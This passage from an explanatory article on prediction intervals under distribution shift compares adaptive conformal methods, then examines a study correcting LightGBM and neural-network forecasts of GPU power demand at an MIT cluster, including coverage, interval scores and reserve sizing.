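| Rolling window | 84.1% | 65.5% | 5.52 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 88.4% | 79.5% | 4.38 |
| Strongly adaptive version | 86.8% | 75.0% | 2.19 |
| Oancea's combined method | 89.0% | 80.7% | 3.10 |

The strongly adaptive version runs several adaptive rules over different stretches of time. The combined method weights errors by age, likelihood ratio, and similarity of inputs and regime, and also adjusts the target miss rate. The combined method had the most reliable coverage, but the strongly adaptive version had shorter intervals and so scored best on 32 of the 48 series.

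In Oancea's simulations, the method that combined every repair ranked last on average by interval score across seven kinds of data, including one with several shifts at once. The combined method covered reliably on real data, but Oancea found that the weights explained only a small part of that reliability. A forecaster who has identified one cause will usually do better with the repair for that cause than with the combined method.

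### Electricity demand at a computing cluster

*Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested an online correction on two models, only one of which needed it. The models forecast the power drawn by 448 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, in an MIT research cluster in 2021. In mid-May of that year, the weekly average number of GPUs in use rose from about 250 to about 350. About 61% of the training period, March to June, came before the rise. The test period, August and September, was entirely at the higher level.

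One model, LightGBM, combines many decision trees and estimates each quantile separately. The other is a neural network that reads the previous 24 hours of data. Yao and colleagues corrected both by shifting each forecast quantile based on its recent errors, measured as the outcome minus the forecast quantile. For example, they added to the 95% quantile the 95th percentile of its errors over the previous 14 days. They used only errors from the same type of period, such as calm or volatile, unless there were fewer than 200 such errors.

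These are the results for hourly forecasts up to 24 hours ahead:

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 63.4% | 25.91 |
| LightGBM, corrected | 87.3% | 20.69 |
| Neural network | 87.6% | 18.59 |
| Neural network, corrected | 87.8% | 20.17 |

The correction worked well for LightGBM. Coverage in the worst type of period rose from 57.3% to 82.2%, and the interval score improved by 20%. The average absolute error of the central forecast hardly changed, from 2.84 to 2.85 kilowatts, so the gain came from moving the limits, not from a better central forecast. Before the correction, LightGBM's intervals averaged only 5.4 kilowatts wide, half the width of the neural network's.

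The correction added only 0.2 points of coverage to the neural network's intervals and lengthened them from 10.9 to 12.6 kilowatts. The interval score is the interval length plus the average penalty for misses. The penalty fell by only about 0.1, so the extra 1.7 kilowatts of length made the score worse. The uncorrected neural network also scored better than the corrected LightGBM, so replacing LightGBM with the neural network would have been a better repair than correcting LightGBM's intervals.

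It is less clear why LightGBM's intervals were so short. Yao and colleagues write that the intervals' length is "consistent with" error spreads learned when use was lower, but they did not retrain the model on later data to test this. They credit the neural network's better coverage to the data it received from the last 24 hours, but LightGBM's inputs also included recent power use and the share of GPUs in use. The neural network had another advantage because the researchers used data from July, after the rise, to decide when to stop training it. LightGBM may also have fitted its training data too closely, which would shorten its intervals even if the cluster had not changed.

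The test covers one cluster over two months, and its 1,440 forecasts overlap heavily because a new 24-hour forecast starts every hour. A 24-point difference in coverage is still too large to dismiss, but the neural network's 0.2-point gain is indistinguishable from zero.

Yao and colleagues also checked whether good hourly intervals were enough to decide how much spare power to hold for a whole day. They aimed for a reserve that would fall short 10% of the time. When they used the neural network's uncorrected forecasts and simulated each hour independently, the reserve was 9.43 kilowatts and fell short only 3.3% of the time. Errors in neighbouring hours had a correlation of 0.90, so real demand varied much less from hour to hour than the simulated demand. Arranging the simulated values to follow the pattern of past errors, without changing the hourly forecast distributions, cut the reserve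 to 7.59 kilowatts, with a shortfall rate of 7.6%, and reduced the total cost by 10.6%.
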